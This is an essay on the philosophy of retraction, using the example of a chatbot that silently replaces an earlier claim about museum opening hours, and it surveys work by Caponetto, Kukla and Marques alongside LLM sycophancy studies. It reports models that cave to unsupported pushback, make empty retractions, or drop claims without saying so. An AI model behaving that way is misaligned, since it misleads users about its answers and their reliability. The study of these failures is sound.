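# Explicit retraction and silent abandonment of earlier claims by chatbots

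## Ways a chatbot can stop standing by something it said

A speaker who no longer stands by an earlier claim can say so, with words such as "I take that back" or "I was wrong about that", or can simply start saying something else. Philosophers of language call the open withdrawal a retraction. Chatbots, which are conversational programs built on large language models, do both.

Suppose a user planning a day trip asks a chatbot whether a town's museum is open on Mondays. The chatbot says it is. The user plans a train journey for Monday, and the conversation moves on to timetables, luggage and lunch. Seven turns later, the user asks for a plan of the day, and the chatbot answers, "Since the museum is closed on Mondays, go on Tuesday."

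If the museum is closed on Mondays, the last reply has saved the user a wasted journey. But it doesn't mention the first answer, and the word "since" presents the closure as something the two of them had already settled. A user who reads quickly may change the train without noticing the contradiction, and one who does notice it has little besides the order of the two statements to help decide which is right.

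### What a claim binds a speaker to

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines asserting as claiming that something is the case. Unlike a question or a wish, an assertion presents something as true and makes the speaker answerable for it. Philosophers differ over what being answerable means. Charles Sanders Peirce thought of it as liability, so a speaker whose claim turns out false is open to blame unless there is a good excuse. Robert Brandom thinks of it more as a duty the speaker takes on to defend the claim when someone questions it, together with permission for the hearer to build on it.

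A speaker who asserts something takes on a commitment, chiefly to give reasons if asked and to let others rely on the claim. In the museum conversation, the user can ask where the opening hours come from and can rely on the answer to buy a Monday ticket. A challenge is a turn in which the other party questions a claim or asks for reasons, such as "How do you know that?" or "That's not true!" On the view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces through Brandom and John MacFarlane, a speaker who faces an appropriate challenge has to defend the claim, leave its defense to whoever supplied the information, or withdraw it. The user in the museum conversation never challenges anything, and the chatbot drops its claim unprompted.

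### Six versions of the last turn

Keep everything up to the user's final request and change only the reply, and the conversation can end in at least six ways.

- Retraction: "I told you earlier that the museum is open on Mondays. That was wrong. It is closed on Mondays, so go on Tuesday."
- Amendment: "I said the museum is open on Mondays. To be exact, it opens only in the afternoon, so take a later train."
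- Denial: "I never said the museum was open on Mondays. It is closed then, so go on Tuesday."
- Silent replacement: "Since it is closed on Mondays, go on Tuesday."
- Empty retraction: "I take back what I said about Mondays. Catch the early train on Monday and you will be at the museum when it opens."
- Dropping the subject: "Start at the cathedral, have lunch by the river, and walk back through the old town."

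A retraction is a speech act that openly ends the commitments created by one of the speaker's own earlier speech acts, provided it meets certain conditions, such as reaching the right audience. Bussière-Caraes, Incurvati and colleagues (2024) point out in *Nevermind* that a speaker who asserts something and later asserts its opposite contradicts themselves, unless they say "I take that back" in between. The retraction removes the force of the first assertion, though it remains true that the speaker made it.

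An amendment changes the content or strength of an earlier claim but still leaves a claim in place. Caponetto's *Actually, Scratch That!* gives an example from the O. J. Simpson trial. A witness first said that a woman "clung on to me" and then, when the lawyer repeated this, said, "Well, she collapsed on me." The witness was still testifying to what happened, but in corrected words. The chatbot can amend the strength of a claim in the same way, by first saying flatly that the museum is open on Mondays and then saying that it is *probably* open.

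Denying a claim is nearly the opposite of retracting it, though the two look similar. A speaker who retracts a claim has to admit having made it, whereas one who says "I never said that" is trying to avoid responsibility for it. Caponetto cites Donald Trump's response in 2014 to a newspaper's report that he had likened Scottish wind farms to the Lockerbie bombing: "Never said it, a total misquote". A chatbot's false denial is easy to catch if the user scrolls up, because the transcript is usually still in the chat window.

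Silent abandonment means ceasing to stand by an earlier claim without saying so. Silent replacement is a form of it in which the speaker also states something incompatible with the earlier claim, without mentioning that claim. People also abandon claims silently. Bussière-Caraes and colleagues give an example in which Shannon announces that Albert should arrive in fifteen minutes. An hour later he hasn't arrived, and when someone asks, Shannon casually replies that he texted to say he was held up. Shannon had stopped standing by the claim some time earlier and never told anyone. The researchers suggest that this damages Shannon's credibility.

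In an empty retraction, the speaker announces a withdrawal but keeps relying on the withdrawn claim. Caponetto calls such a person an inconsistent retractor. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, found something similar in two of Google's older models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In their example, a user wants help polishing a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the assistant guesses that this means a board meeting. After learning that the memo is for an engineering postmortem, it acknowledges the correction but still writes a memo that reads like a board presentation. In their tests, the contamination score, which measures traces of the old reading, was about twice as high in coding tasks as in writing tasks (0.256 against 0.125). This fits their suggestion that early assumptions get built into a program's structure. The parallel with empty retraction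 is inexact, because these models kept relying on a guess about the user's wishes, which they may not have asserted.

### Whether the claim changed and whether the chatbot said so

Two yes-or-no questions sort most of these cases. Did the claim change? Did the chatbot announce a change?

| | The chatbot announces a change | The chatbot announces no change |
|---|---|---|
| The claim changes | Retraction; amendment | Silent replacement; denial; dropping the subject, if the chatbot no longer stands by the claim |
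| The claim stays the same | Empty retraction | The chatbot still stands by the claim ("Take the early train on Monday") |

Denial sits on the right because the chatbot announces no change and falsely insists that there was nothing to change. Dropping the subject is harder to place. If a plan leaves out the museum, the chatbot may have abandoned its claim about Mondays, or it may still stand by that claim and prefer the cathedral. A reader of the transcript can't tell which until the user asks.

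Amendment belongs on the left only when the speaker flags it, as in the museum example. *RankJudge* (2026) generates artificial conversations with planted faults to test how well models grade other models, and one of these faults is an unflagged amendment. The instructions require the simulated assistant to shift a qualifier, so that a "primary factor" in one turn becomes "one of several factors" in a later one, and to choose wording that doesn't reveal the conflict. A reader can find the fault only by comparing the two turns.

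A chatbot's apology is a weak sign that it has changed its answer. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer questions and then met each answer with a scripted challenge, such as "That's completely false." An automated judge sorted the 32,340 replies by what happened to the claim. The models kept it in 65.0% of replies, modified it in 18.4%, abandoned it in 15.1% and replaced it with a different claim in 1.5%. The judge separately recorded explicit apologies, which appeared in about a third of replies. Of the replies with an apology, 58.7% kept the original claim, compared with 68.1% of those without one.

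A chatbot can apologize without withdrawing its claim ("I apologize, the capital of the UK is in fact London"), so these replies are not all empty retractions. The coding scheme also has no label for an explicit "I take that back", so the abandoned claims may have been retracted explicitly or dropped silently. Two human annotators agreed on whether there was an apology in 97% of replies, but on what had happened to the claim in only 69%. Much of the difficulty lay in judging how far a claim had been revised, because even with a codebook it is hard to distinguish amending a claim from keeping it.

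### Why counting changed answers is not enough

Many experiments on chatbots under pressure report a flip rate, the share of cases in which the model's answer after some intervention differs from its answer before. Take 100 museum conversations in which the chatbot first says "open on Mondays". If the only changes are retractions followed by the opposite claim, silent replacements and denials, the flip rate is their total divided by 100. Thirty retractions alone give a flip rate of 30%, and so do thirty silent replacements. More data of the same kind can't distinguish the two, because the flip rate depends only on the total. Empty retractions count as cases in which the chatbot held firm, because the final answer is still "Monday".

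In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed short conversations about 760,000 times across eleven models. Each replay contained a question, an answer already given and one line of pushback from the user, and they compared it with an otherwise identical replay without the pushback. In the least restrictive format, the model writes freely and then states its verdict in a fixed closing line. A flip is a closing verdict that differs from the earlier one, so the flip rate is the same whether or not the model owns up to its first answer before that line.

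Huang and Zhang make a different objection to flip rates, which is that they lump together a model that corrects itself and a model that caves in. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separates the two by checking the answers against the truth. A model that abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back with no new information counts as yielding without support, and a model that fixes a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence counts as updating rationally. This division is useful, but it covers whether the model should have changed its answer, not whether it told the user. The museum chatbot may have corrected itself silently. In an illustration from Alnasser and colleagues, a model correctly names London as the capital of the UK, but when the user contradicts it without giving a reason, it apologises for the oversight and openly changes its answer to Edinburgh,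 which is wrong.

### Changes that are not changes of position

An early turn and a late one sometimes conflict without the chatbot having changed its position, because the facts have changed in between. Suppose the chatbot looks the museum up before its last reply and finds a notice from that morning saying that, from this week, the museum no longer opens on Mondays. Replying "It has just stopped opening on Mondays" does not contradict the first answer, which was true at the time and which the chatbot still believes was true then.

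If the chatbot had instead said that the museum *will* be open next Monday, the morning's notice would make that claim false, and the chatbot would have something to retract. Retracting it need not mean admitting a fault. Caponetto imagines a speaker who says that Tom is coming to dinner, because Tom promised to, and retracts the claim when Tom's car breaks down. Nobody could fairly blame the speaker for the original claim.

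The user may also have asked for something different. "Redo the plan for Tuesday, I can't get Monday off" calls for a new itinerary, which will conflict with the old one on nearly every line. The chatbot has not gone back on anything, because the request changed. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tests eight models on conversations of roughly this kind, in which a proposal to change the task either succeeds or fails. Accuracy was 5.55 percentage points lower when the proposal succeeded, and 8.06 points lower when it failed, than in conversations with no such proposal. Neutral discussion that changed nothing lowered accuracy by 4.43 points, so much of the loss seems to come from the extra talk. When the proposal succeeds, the right final answer fits the new task, so penalizing every changed output would penalize a model for following instructions.

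### How the earlier claim reaches the later turn

A chatbot produces each turn from the text of the conversation so far. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who connect their own software to the company's Claude models, explains that the connection is "stateless" by default, which means it keeps nothing between requests and every request has to include the whole conversation. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes requests to its models in the same way. Both companies can also store the conversation for the programmer, but OpenAI still treats the earlier turns as input to each new reply and charges for them.

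So when the chatbot writes "since it is closed on Mondays", the text it is working from normally still includes its earlier claim that the museum is open on Mondays. Earlier turns may drop out if a very long conversation outgrows the context window, the limit on how much text a model can handle in one request. But nine or ten short turns about a day trip are far below that limit, so forgetting is a poor explanation for the museum case.

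The model receives the earlier sentence as a message labeled "assistant". The label does not require the model to defend or withdraw the sentence, nor does it guarantee that the model wrote it. Anthropic tells programmers that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude and that they can write such messages themselves. It is disputed whether a system that works this way asserts anything in the sense that makes a speaker answerable.

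The user with the Monday ticket still relied on the first answer, as one would rely on a clerk at an information desk, so the missing retraction seems to matter. Whether it does depends partly on norms. Does a speaker who silently replaces a claim break a commitment, and does a chatbot have commitments to break? The other questions are about behaviour, namely how often models drop their claims, how often they retract them explicitly, and what leads them to do so.

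## What a retraction does and what it takes to make one

Suppose the museum chatbot had said "I take back what I told you about Mondays" before proposing Tuesday. The user would no longer be entitled to ask it to back up the claim that the museum is open on Mondays, or to repeat the claim to a friend on the chatbot's authority. But the user would still remember the first answer, and might already have bought a train ticket for Monday.

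Caponetto's definition of retraction depends on this difference. She calls a retraction a higher-order speech act, meaning one that operates on another speech act. Its function is to make the normative effects of the earlier act "no longer valid". Normative effects are the duties, rights and permissions that people create by speaking. An order creates a duty for the recipient, and a promise creates one for the speaker. The normative effects of an assertion include the speaker's commitment to give reasons.

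This explains why a chatbot can apologize without withdrawing its claim. An apology is about an earlier speech act but doesn't operate on it.

Speakers can retract much more than assertions. In 2000 Al Gore conceded the US presidential election to George W. Bush, then retracted the concession when the count in Florida tightened. The filmmaker Lars von Trier apologized in 2011 for sympathetic remarks about Hitler and later retracted the apology.

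Caponetto describes retraction as retrospective but not retroactive. The normative effects of the earlier act end when the speaker retracts it, but it stays true that they held until then. The museum user was therefore entitled to rely on the chatbot's first answer until the chatbot retracted it. Retraction doesn't automatically end the causal effects of the earlier act. The museum user has still paid for the train ticket, and someone who was insulted by a claim may be just as angry after the speaker retracts it, even though the speaker no longer has to defend it.

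### Eight conditions

J. L. Austin, who founded the theory of speech acts, held that a speech act has to meet certain conditions to work properly. If some of these fail, the act is void, as when someone with no authority to marry people conducts a wedding. If others fail, the act is defective but still takes effect, as with a lie, which is a defective assertion but one the liar still has to answer for.

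Caponetto lists eight conditions that apply to every kind of retraction. If any of the first six fails, the speaker has retracted nothing. If the seventh or eighth fails, the retraction is generally defective but still takes effect.

1. *The earlier act came first.* The gap can be tiny. In "It's open on Mondays... scratch that, it's closed", the claim and its retraction share a turn. A later-turn retraction comes after the other party has had a chance to build on the claim.
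2. *The earlier act took effect.* It may have been defective, so a liar can retract a lie. But if a fake police officer demands a driver's license and then "retracts" the order, the driver never had a duty to obey, and the officer has no order to retract.
3. *The same speaker performed both acts.* A parent who says of an eight-year-old, "He takes it back", is really inviting the child to retract, and the child does so by nodding. An organization counts as one speaker. Amnesty International gave Aung San Suu Kyi an award in 2009 and withdrew it in 2018 under a secretary general who had not been in office in 2009.
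4. *The relevant audience recognizes the retraction.* This is uptake. Someone who has promised to meet a friend at the airport can't cancel the promise by muttering to themselves on the couch, or by telling a third person.
5. *The earlier act's effects were still in force.* Nobody can retract an order that someone has already carried out, or retract the same claim twice in a row.
6. *Those effects are of a kind that a speaker can end.* A greeting seems to be beyond retraction, because the other person has already been greeted.
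7. *The speaker wants to undo the earlier act and believes that the words will do it.*
8. *The speaker's later behavior fits the retraction.* An empty retraction fails this one.

Some speech acts place further demands on retraction. Someone who goes back on a promise arguably owes the other person a reason, while a boss who cancels an order usually doesn't. A speaker can retract a promise only until they keep it, but the commitments of an assertion have in principle no end date, so the museum chatbot would still have something to retract seven turns or seven days later. Bussière-Caraes and colleagues put a practical limit on this by requiring a retraction to be relevant. A 75-year-old woman who announces, out of nowhere, that she takes back what she said at age five about wanting to visit the amusement park will only puzzle her listeners.

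The fourth condition also needs some interpretation, because the original audience may be scattered. For a claim in a published philosophy paper, Caponetto takes the relevant audience to be the philosophical community, so the author has to retract it in a paper or a book, not over drinks with a friend. Bussière-Caraes and colleagues think a politician can take back a pledge made in one debate during another with entirely different participants, as long as the first group could in principle hear of the retraction. Under either rule, a chatbot couldn't retract its claim to the museum user by giving somebody else the correct hours in a private conversation.

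The seventh condition requires the speaker to have a want and a belief. It is one of the two conditions that a speaker can fail without voiding the retraction, so a speaker with neither could still make a valid one.

A chatbot that silently replaces its claim may meet every condition that concerns the earlier act, since it made the claim, and the claim took effect and was still in force. But it hasn't produced anything the user can readily recognize as a withdrawal. *Relativism and Retraction*, which defends a theory of truth that relies on retraction, requires the speaker to target the earlier assertion itself, with words such as "I was wrong" or "scratch that". On its account, falling silent is not retracting, and even admitting that the earlier claim is false is not enough. Stating the opposite also falls short because it is a further assertion with a different content, though philosophers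 dispute whether it can sometimes serve as a retraction.

### Annulment, amendment and denial

Speakers have other ways of dealing with something they have said, and Caponetto separates three of them from retraction.

Annulment applies to acts that people believed had taken effect but never did. A couple may live as married for years before learning that the priest at their wedding was a fraud. An annulment shows that there was no marriage, whereas a retraction ends something that existed. If the museum chatbot's first answer had been sample text that the app displayed by mistake, a notice explaining this would be closer to an annulment than to a retraction, because the user would learn that nobody had ever vouched for the opening hours.

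Speakers can amend requests as well as claims. In the film *Gone, Baby, Gone*, a police captain asks a private investigator to do something for a child's sake, then says, "I'm begging you." The captain still wants the same thing, but the plea gives the investigator a stronger reason to agree. Amending a guess into a flat assertion instead increases the speaker's commitment. When a chatbot moves from "I'd guess it's open on Mondays" to "Yes, it's open on Mondays," the user can expect it to have better reasons for the claim.

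A speaker who resorts to denial can deny saying the words or deny only what they amounted to. In *All About Eve*, a playwright does the latter when he tells his wife that he didn't promise a young actress the lead in his next play and only said that she would be fine for the part. The museum chatbot would do the same if it said, "I didn't tell you it was open, I only said that most museums are."

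Paterson (2023), in *On Disavowal*, uses one story to illustrate denial, retraction and a third response that is easily confused with them. A host mistakenly sends a party invitation to an enemy. When the enemy turns up, the host says, "I didn't invite you!", which is a denial. The enemy produces the invitation, and the host tears it up, which is an attempt at retraction. The other guests protest, so the host lets the enemy stay but insists that the invitation was a clerical error. Paterson calls this last response a disavowal. The speaker admits the act, condemns it and explains what went wrong, but leaves its effects in place.

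A disavowal is useful to someone who can't retract. Paterson's main example is a juror who had voted to sentence Melissa Lucio to death in Texas and wrote in 2022, as the execution approached, that the vote had been wrong. The juror could not take the vote back. Disavowing an assertion can look odder, because the speaker may know the claim is false and still not retract it. Some scholars do this in later editions of their books, noting that certain claims are mistaken but keeping them in print as part of the history of a debate.

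Whether a denial protects the speaker depends partly on what the hearer can show. Berstler's *Non-Epistemic Deniability* describes a theory by Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou in which a speaker has deniability if, after a denial, the hearer would not know whether the speaker did what they deny doing. The denial need not be plausible. In the central example, a white real estate agent tells a Black couple that they might be more comfortable in a neighboring town, which is historically Black, and then denies that race has anything to do with it. The couple may find this outrageous and still not know what the agent meant. If only knowledge entitles people to act on a claim, they can't properly file a discrimination complaint based on that remark. Dinges and Zakkou's final version replaces knowledge with a more general test, which is whether the hearer's evidence permits them to treat the accusation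 as a reason for acting.

Berstler argues that other kinds of rules can also protect a speaker, even when everyone knows what the speaker was trying to do. A witness named Bronston, asked under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, replied that his company had had one for about six months. He meant the court to infer, falsely, that he had never had one himself. Since the US Supreme Court decided his case in 1973, witnesses have been more or less free to mislead in this way without committing perjury, because they never assert the falsehood.

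On either theory, the museum chatbot gains little by denying a plain statement, but it can gain more by denying an implied claim. If it had written, "The museum opens at ten, so take the early train on Monday", it could later write, "I never said that it opens on Mondays", and the transcript would show that this was literally true. *"Those Are Your Words, Not Mine!"* (Boogaart, Jansen and van Leeuwen, 2020) describes arguers who do this, accepting responsibility for their explicit words but not for what they implied.

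### Giving up a claim to be entitled

In a 2021 chapter, Quill Kukla and Dan Steinberg describe retraction in terms of the speaker's entitlement, the standing someone needs to perform a speech act. A doctor who orders a secretary to reschedule an appointment implicitly claims the authority to give that order. On Kukla and Steinberg's view, a doctor who retracts the order gives up that claim.

Caponetto accepts this but thinks that Kukla and Steinberg sometimes confuse giving up the *claim* with giving up the *entitlement*. The doctor still has authority over the secretary and can issue the same order again ten minutes later. Caponetto adds that a retractor mainly gives up whatever rights the earlier act created. In Kukla and Steinberg's own example, a professor asks a question after a talk, notices that a graduate student who rarely speaks also wanted to ask one, and withdraws the question.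 The professor is still as entitled to ask questions as before, but no longer has a right to an answer.

Kukla's later account, in *The Ethics of Retraction*, avoids the slide. A retractor commits not to *use* the entitlement, whether or not they still have it. Speakers can therefore retract an assertion they are still justified in making, perhaps because they don't want their name attached to it. This undercuts Kent Bach and Robert Harnish's older view that retracting a claim commits the speaker to its opposite. The museum chatbot could say, "I take that back, I have no way of checking the opening hours", and the museum might still be open on Mondays.

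For Kukla and Steinberg, whether a retraction succeeds can depend on what the speaker does afterward. They imagine a tech mogul who says in an interview that women don't make good programmers. Under pressure, the mogul claims to retract this and adds "I was wrong to generalize the way I did", but goes on hiring only men. They conclude that the retraction fails because the mogul is still acting on the entitlement to the original claim.

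Caponetto replies that the retraction did take effect. If it had failed, the mogul would still have to defend the original claim. But if a reporter at a later press conference asked for evidence that women make bad programmers, the mogul could answer that they had taken that claim back, and Caponetto thinks this answer would be legitimate. She finds the fault in the explanation that came with the retraction. "I was wrong to generalize" is itself an assertion, and the hiring suggests that the mogul doesn't believe it, which makes the retraction defective.

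Her test is a good one, and it also shows that the dispute matters little for some empty retractions. One example is the chatbot that withdraws its claim about Mondays and then sends the user to the museum on Monday anyway. On Caponetto's view, the user can no longer demand reasons for the withdrawn claim. But the new advice presupposes that the museum opens on Monday, and the user can demand reasons for that, so the chatbot has to defend the same claim either way. The two views differ when the inconsistency is purely in what someone does, as with the mogul's hiring.

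### What stays behind

Kukla argues that a retraction almost never restores the normative situation that preceded the retracted act, disputing Caponetto, who once wrote that a successful retraction should. Kukla compares retraction to *kintsugi*, the Japanese art of mending broken pottery with precious metal so that the cracks remain visible. A person who proposes marriage and then takes it back is in a different position from one who never proposed. By then the couple may have invited guests, and friends may have changed their plans. Similarly, someone who has received a warning has still been warned after the speaker withdraws it.

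Kukla acknowledges that Caponetto's newer account is more careful, and Caponetto concedes much of the point by calling retraction "retrospective but not retroactive". They still disagree about which effects survive a retraction. Caponetto emphasizes causal ones, such as hurt feelings. Kukla insists that some normative effects survive too, and that only the central one has to be removed. For an assertion, the central effect is presumably the speaker's duty to defend the claim and the hearer's permission to rely on it.

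This affects what a speaker still owes after retracting. Kukla discusses someone whose terrible advice has already led to harm. "Never mind, I take back that advice" would be the wrong response, because the adviser needs to apologize, accept responsibility and help put things right. The museum user who bought a Monday ticket has been harmed in a similar but milder way. A retraction would stop the user from continuing to rely on the claim, but help with exchanging the ticket would be more useful.

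A retracted claim can also still count as evidence. Kukla borrows an example from Matthew Vermaire in which Zane, an environmental scientist, states that pollution from a paint factory killed a river's trout. Zane takes the statement back later, when the factory's owner is considering Zane for a well-paid job. Anyone who knows the story will recognize the motive and have as much reason as before to blame the factory. Kukla concludes that Zane has withdrawn an assurance, so people are no longer entitled to rely on Zane's word, but has not retracted the assertion, because nobody believes Zane has given up the entitlement to it. A chatbot that gives a well-supported answer and takes it back as soon as the user seems displeased is in some ways like Zane. The user can no longer hold the chatbot to the answer, but the answer may still be better evidence of the truth than the retraction.

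### Whether the hearer can refuse

In the accounts so far, the hearer only has to recognize the retraction. Bussière-Caraes and colleagues go further and treat a retraction as a proposal to undo an earlier act, which the other party can accept or reject.

Their evidence is that people do reject retractions. Shannon bets Raymond sixpence that it will rain tomorrow, glances at the forecast and tries to take the bet back, but Raymond says, "Too late." An employee resigns in a rage, learns that this means no severance pay, and tries to withdraw the resignation, but the employer refuses. The weaker party can refuse as well. A parent promises a daughter a pony, finds out what ponies cost and says, "I take it back." The daughter answers, "You can't, you promised!" Her protest makes sense even if she never gets a pony, but it wouldn't if the parent's words had already ended the promise, because she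 would have nothing left to appeal to.

Caponetto raised the counterexample of a general who cancels an order to attack at dawn. The order lapses even if the soldiers don't agree. Bussière-Caraes and colleagues answer that the general's rank guarantees acceptance, just as it does for the general's orders and statements. Similarly, a judge can compel a lawyer to withdraw a question whether or not anyone else agrees.

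Kukla thinks that the proposal view makes retraction too hard, because people who said they were retracting something would not yet be doing so. Kukla adds that every speech act needs some cooperation from its audience, and that this is no reason to call them all proposals. Bussière-Caraes and colleagues can accept this comparison with other speech acts, since they follow Robert Stalnaker in treating assertions as proposals too, so this part of the dispute is largely about the word "proposal". There is a more substantive disagreement about whether the audience can keep the earlier act in force by refusing the retraction. Caponetto says that it can for some acts, such as a knight's oath of loyalty to a queen, from which only the queen can release him. For other acts, the audience only has to recognize the retraction.

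A hearer probably can't refuse the retraction of a simple factual claim. The clearest refusals involve bets, promises and resignations, where the hearer stands to lose something the speaker owes them. If the museum user replied, "You can't take that back, I've bought a ticket", the user would be holding the chatbot responsible for the trouble it caused. The claim still wouldn't stand in any useful sense, because neither party would go on treating the museum as open.

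A retraction can still fail to convince the hearer. In Kukla's example, someone says "I am hungry", and when a companion offers to stop for food, says "Never mind, I am not hungry at all, I retract." The companion will probably keep believing the speaker is hungry, and will want an explanation for the change. A chatbot that says only "I take that back" likewise leaves the user with two answers and no reason to prefer the second.

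### Rolling the conversation back and replaying it

An accepted retraction also raises the problem of what happens to everything the parties said between the original claim and its retraction. Bussière-Caraes and colleagues model this by combining two standard ideas. One is Stalnaker's picture of common ground as a set of possible worlds, or complete ways things might be. The set contains every world that fits what the parties have agreed on so far, so each accepted assertion shrinks it. The other is David Lewis's comparison of a conversation to a baseball game in which everyone keeps score. The conversational record lists each move and the change it made.

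Let P be the claim that the museum is open on Monday, and Q the claim that the user's train arrives at 11:30. If we ignore everything else in the museum conversation, there are four possible worlds, one for each combination of P or not-P with Q or not-Q.

The chatbot asserts P, that the museum is open, and the user accepts it. This rules out the two worlds in which the museum is closed and leaves two others. The user then asserts Q, that the train arrives at 11:30, which leaves only the world in which P and Q are both true. The chatbot concludes, "So Monday works."

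Now the chatbot learns that the museum is closed on Mondays. If it adds not-P without retracting P, it asks the user to rule out every world in which P is true. The only world left is one of those, so the set becomes empty, which means that the parties' agreed information contradicts itself. In practice the user may reject the new claim, quietly drop the old one, or fail to notice the conflict, but the chatbot hasn't said which claim to keep.

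An open retraction avoids this. The parties use the record to find where the chatbot asserted P and return the common ground to its state just before that. Then they replay the later moves without the assertion.

| Step | Worlds left | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the conversation | P and Q; P and not-Q; not-P and Q; not-P and not-Q | 4 |
| The chatbot asserts P | P and Q; P and not-Q | 2 |
| The user asserts Q | P and Q | 1 |
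| The chatbot says "So Monday works" | P and Q | 1 |
| The chatbot retracts P, and the parties roll back | P and Q; P and not-Q; not-P and Q; not-P and not-Q | 4 |
| They replay Q | P and Q; not-P and Q | 2 |
| They try to replay "So Monday works" | P and Q; not-P and Q | 2 |
| The chatbot asserts not-P | not-P and Q | 1 |

The replay preserves Q. If the parties only returned to the state before P, all four worlds would be open again, and the user would have to repeat the train's arrival time. The museum's closure does not affect the train timetable, so Q can be accepted again. The replay leaves two worlds, which differ only in whether the museum is open, so the chatbot can now assert not-P without contradiction.

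The retraction also removes "Monday works" from the common ground, because it was a conclusion from P. On the model, a statement of the form "A, therefore B" takes for granted that A is already common ground. When the parties reach "So Monday works" in the replay, P is no longer common ground, so the statement has no effect. They can't just delete P and leave the rest of the conversation alone, because "Monday works" means that the user can visit the museum on Monday, which is true only if the museum is open then. If it stayed in the common ground, it would rule out every world in which the museum is closed then, which would restore the retracted claim.

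The record still contains the original assertion of P and now also contains the retraction. If the chatbot had said from the start that the museum was closed on Mondays, the common ground would be the same, with one world in which the museum is closed and the train arrives at 11:30. Only the record would differ. Kukla argues that no account of this type, which tracks the contents that speakers add to or subtract from a conversational score, can fully explain retraction. Speakers also retract questions, orders and invitations, and retractions cause disturbance well beyond the conversation. Bussière-Caraes and colleagues develop the model only for assertions, where it explains which later statements fall and which stand.

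It also explains why retractions are demanding. The speaker has to admit that a move was misguided, and everyone has to work out what depended on it. Bussière-Caraes and colleagues imagine Shannon planning a weekend trip around John's forecast of rain. When John retracts the forecast, the plans to pack an umbrella and avoid the beach are dropped, but the choice of food can stay. Shannon might well ask, "Wait, so what are we packing now?", and the two may have to settle that together.

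The museum user faces the same work, and few of the things that depended on P will be marked with a "so". The retraction doesn't affect the train's arrival time, but the user may need to reconsider taking that train on Monday, along with any lunch reservation near the museum. A retraction that names the withdrawn claim tells the user where to start looking. It would help more if the chatbot also listed what depended on the claim: "I was wrong about Mondays, so the Monday train and the lunch plan need to change too."

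## When a speaker is required to retract

Retracting a claim takes effort from both speaker and listener, and a speaker who could retract may prefer not to. Often a retraction would only be helpful or polite, and nobody could fairly complain if the speaker didn't make one. Philosophers disagree about when a speaker must retract, that is, when staying silent would break a rule or wrong someone.

Marques's *Relative Correctness* quotes MacFarlane's 2005 proposal that a speaker who asserts something takes on three commitments. The speaker must withdraw the claim if someone shows it to be untrue, justify it if someone appropriately challenges it, and accept responsibility if someone else acts on it and it proves untrue. These commitments suggest three possible grounds for a duty to retract: the claim is false, the speaker has failed to answer a challenge, or somebody is relying on the claim.

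The grounds often coincide, but they lead to different conclusions about the museum conversation. The claim about Mondays was false, and the user planned a journey around it but never challenged it. If only an unmet challenge creates a duty to retract, the chatbot had no such duty. If falsity creates the duty, the chatbot had to retract whether or not the user had made plans. If reliance creates it, the chatbot should have corrected the claim before the user paid for a Monday ticket, but would have had a much weaker duty to someone who was just curious.

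### Falsity

Michael Dummett thought that a speaker must withdraw an assertion that proves incorrect. Marques (2024), in *Falsity and Retraction*, turns this into the rule that a speaker must retract an assertion if it is false.

Under MacFarlane's Retraction Rule, from the 2014 book *Assessment Sensitivity*, a speaker in context c2 must retract a claim p that they asserted in context c1, and have not already retracted, if p is not true as used at c1 and assessed from c2. The context of use, c1, is the situation in which the speaker makes the claim, and it determines such things as which building "the museum" refers to. The context of assessment, c2, is the situation of the person judging the claim, including their tastes and information. In this rule, that person is the original speaker at a later time.

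The second context makes no difference to a claim about opening hours. If the museum was closed on Mondays when the chatbot said it was open, the claim is untrue whoever judges it, and the rule requires the same thing as Dummett's. It requires more where truth seems to depend on taste. In MacFarlane's example, ten-year-old Joey loves fish sticks and says that they are tasty, but by twenty Joey dislikes them. The old claim is untrue by Joey's present tastes, so Joey has to retract it. Joey did nothing wrong at ten, because under MacFarlane's companion rule, whether a speaker may assert something depends only on the speaker's standards at the time.

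MacFarlane treats claims about what might be the case the same way. Sally says "Joe might be in Boston" when nothing she knows rules it out, and then learns that Joe is in Berkeley. On MacFarlane's view, she has to take back what she said.

This view is a form of relativism. Its main opponents, the contextualists, think that Joey's tastes at ten permanently settle whether Joey's claim is true. Both sides agree that Joey may call fish sticks tasty at ten, but they disagree about whether Joey has to retract the claim at twenty. A dispute about the meaning of words like "tasty" and "might" therefore became a dispute about retraction, and most of the experiments on required retraction come from it.

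Marques has several objections to the Retraction Rule. In one, Smith says that crème brûlée is tasty, but knows that everyone in the family stops enjoying sweets at 60 and expects to do the same. Under the rule, Smith is making a claim while knowing that it will have to be withdrawn, although the dessert won't have changed. Marques thinks that a sincere and rational Smith would make the claim anyway and would do nothing wrong by standing by it at 60. The objection builds on Gareth Evans's challenge that if the same assertion is correct now and incorrect later, a speaker who wants to speak correctly doesn't know what to aim at.

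The rule also treats other people's tastes differently from the speaker's own later tastes. Marques imagines Jones, an opera expert who prefers Renata Tebaldi to Maria Callas, lecturing to a society of Callas admirers. Every member thinks Jones is wrong, but MacFarlane agrees that Jones need not retract, because the rule ignores other people's standards. Marques replies that if Jones's tastes were different in twenty years, the later Jones would be one more critic with different standards, no better placed to judge than the society is now.

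Marques compares this with the British government's refusal in 2012 to pardon the mathematician Alan Turing. The justice minister said that the courts had properly convicted Turing under the law of the time, although that law now seemed cruel and absurd. On this reasoning, the standard was at fault, but the verdict that applied it could stand. Turing received a royal pardon the following year, which weakens the comparison.

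Speakers also sometimes refuse to retract, and seem entitled to. Marques, in *The Case against Semantic Relativism*, suggests that Sally could reply, "I didn't say Joe is in Boston; I said he might be." MacFarlane answers that Sally may have meant only that her information at the time left the possibility open, in which case her claim remains true. Marques doubts that ordinary speakers' intentions are precise enough to distinguish this claim from one that new information can make untrue.

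A claim that a speaker should retract may not be false. For example, someone might tell a driver that there is a gas station around the corner, then realize that the driver will assume it is open. In Marques's view, the speaker may retract the statement because of what the driver will infer, even though the gas station is there. Marques therefore thinks that relativists can't conclude that a claim was false just because the speaker retracted it. Marques (2018), in *Retractions*, goes further and denies that a retraction rule is part of what defines assertion.

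These objections don't affect plain factual claims. Marques calls all three of MacFarlane's original commitments reasonable as long as a claim's truth doesn't depend on who is judging it, and says that speakers should retract a claim that someone has proved false.

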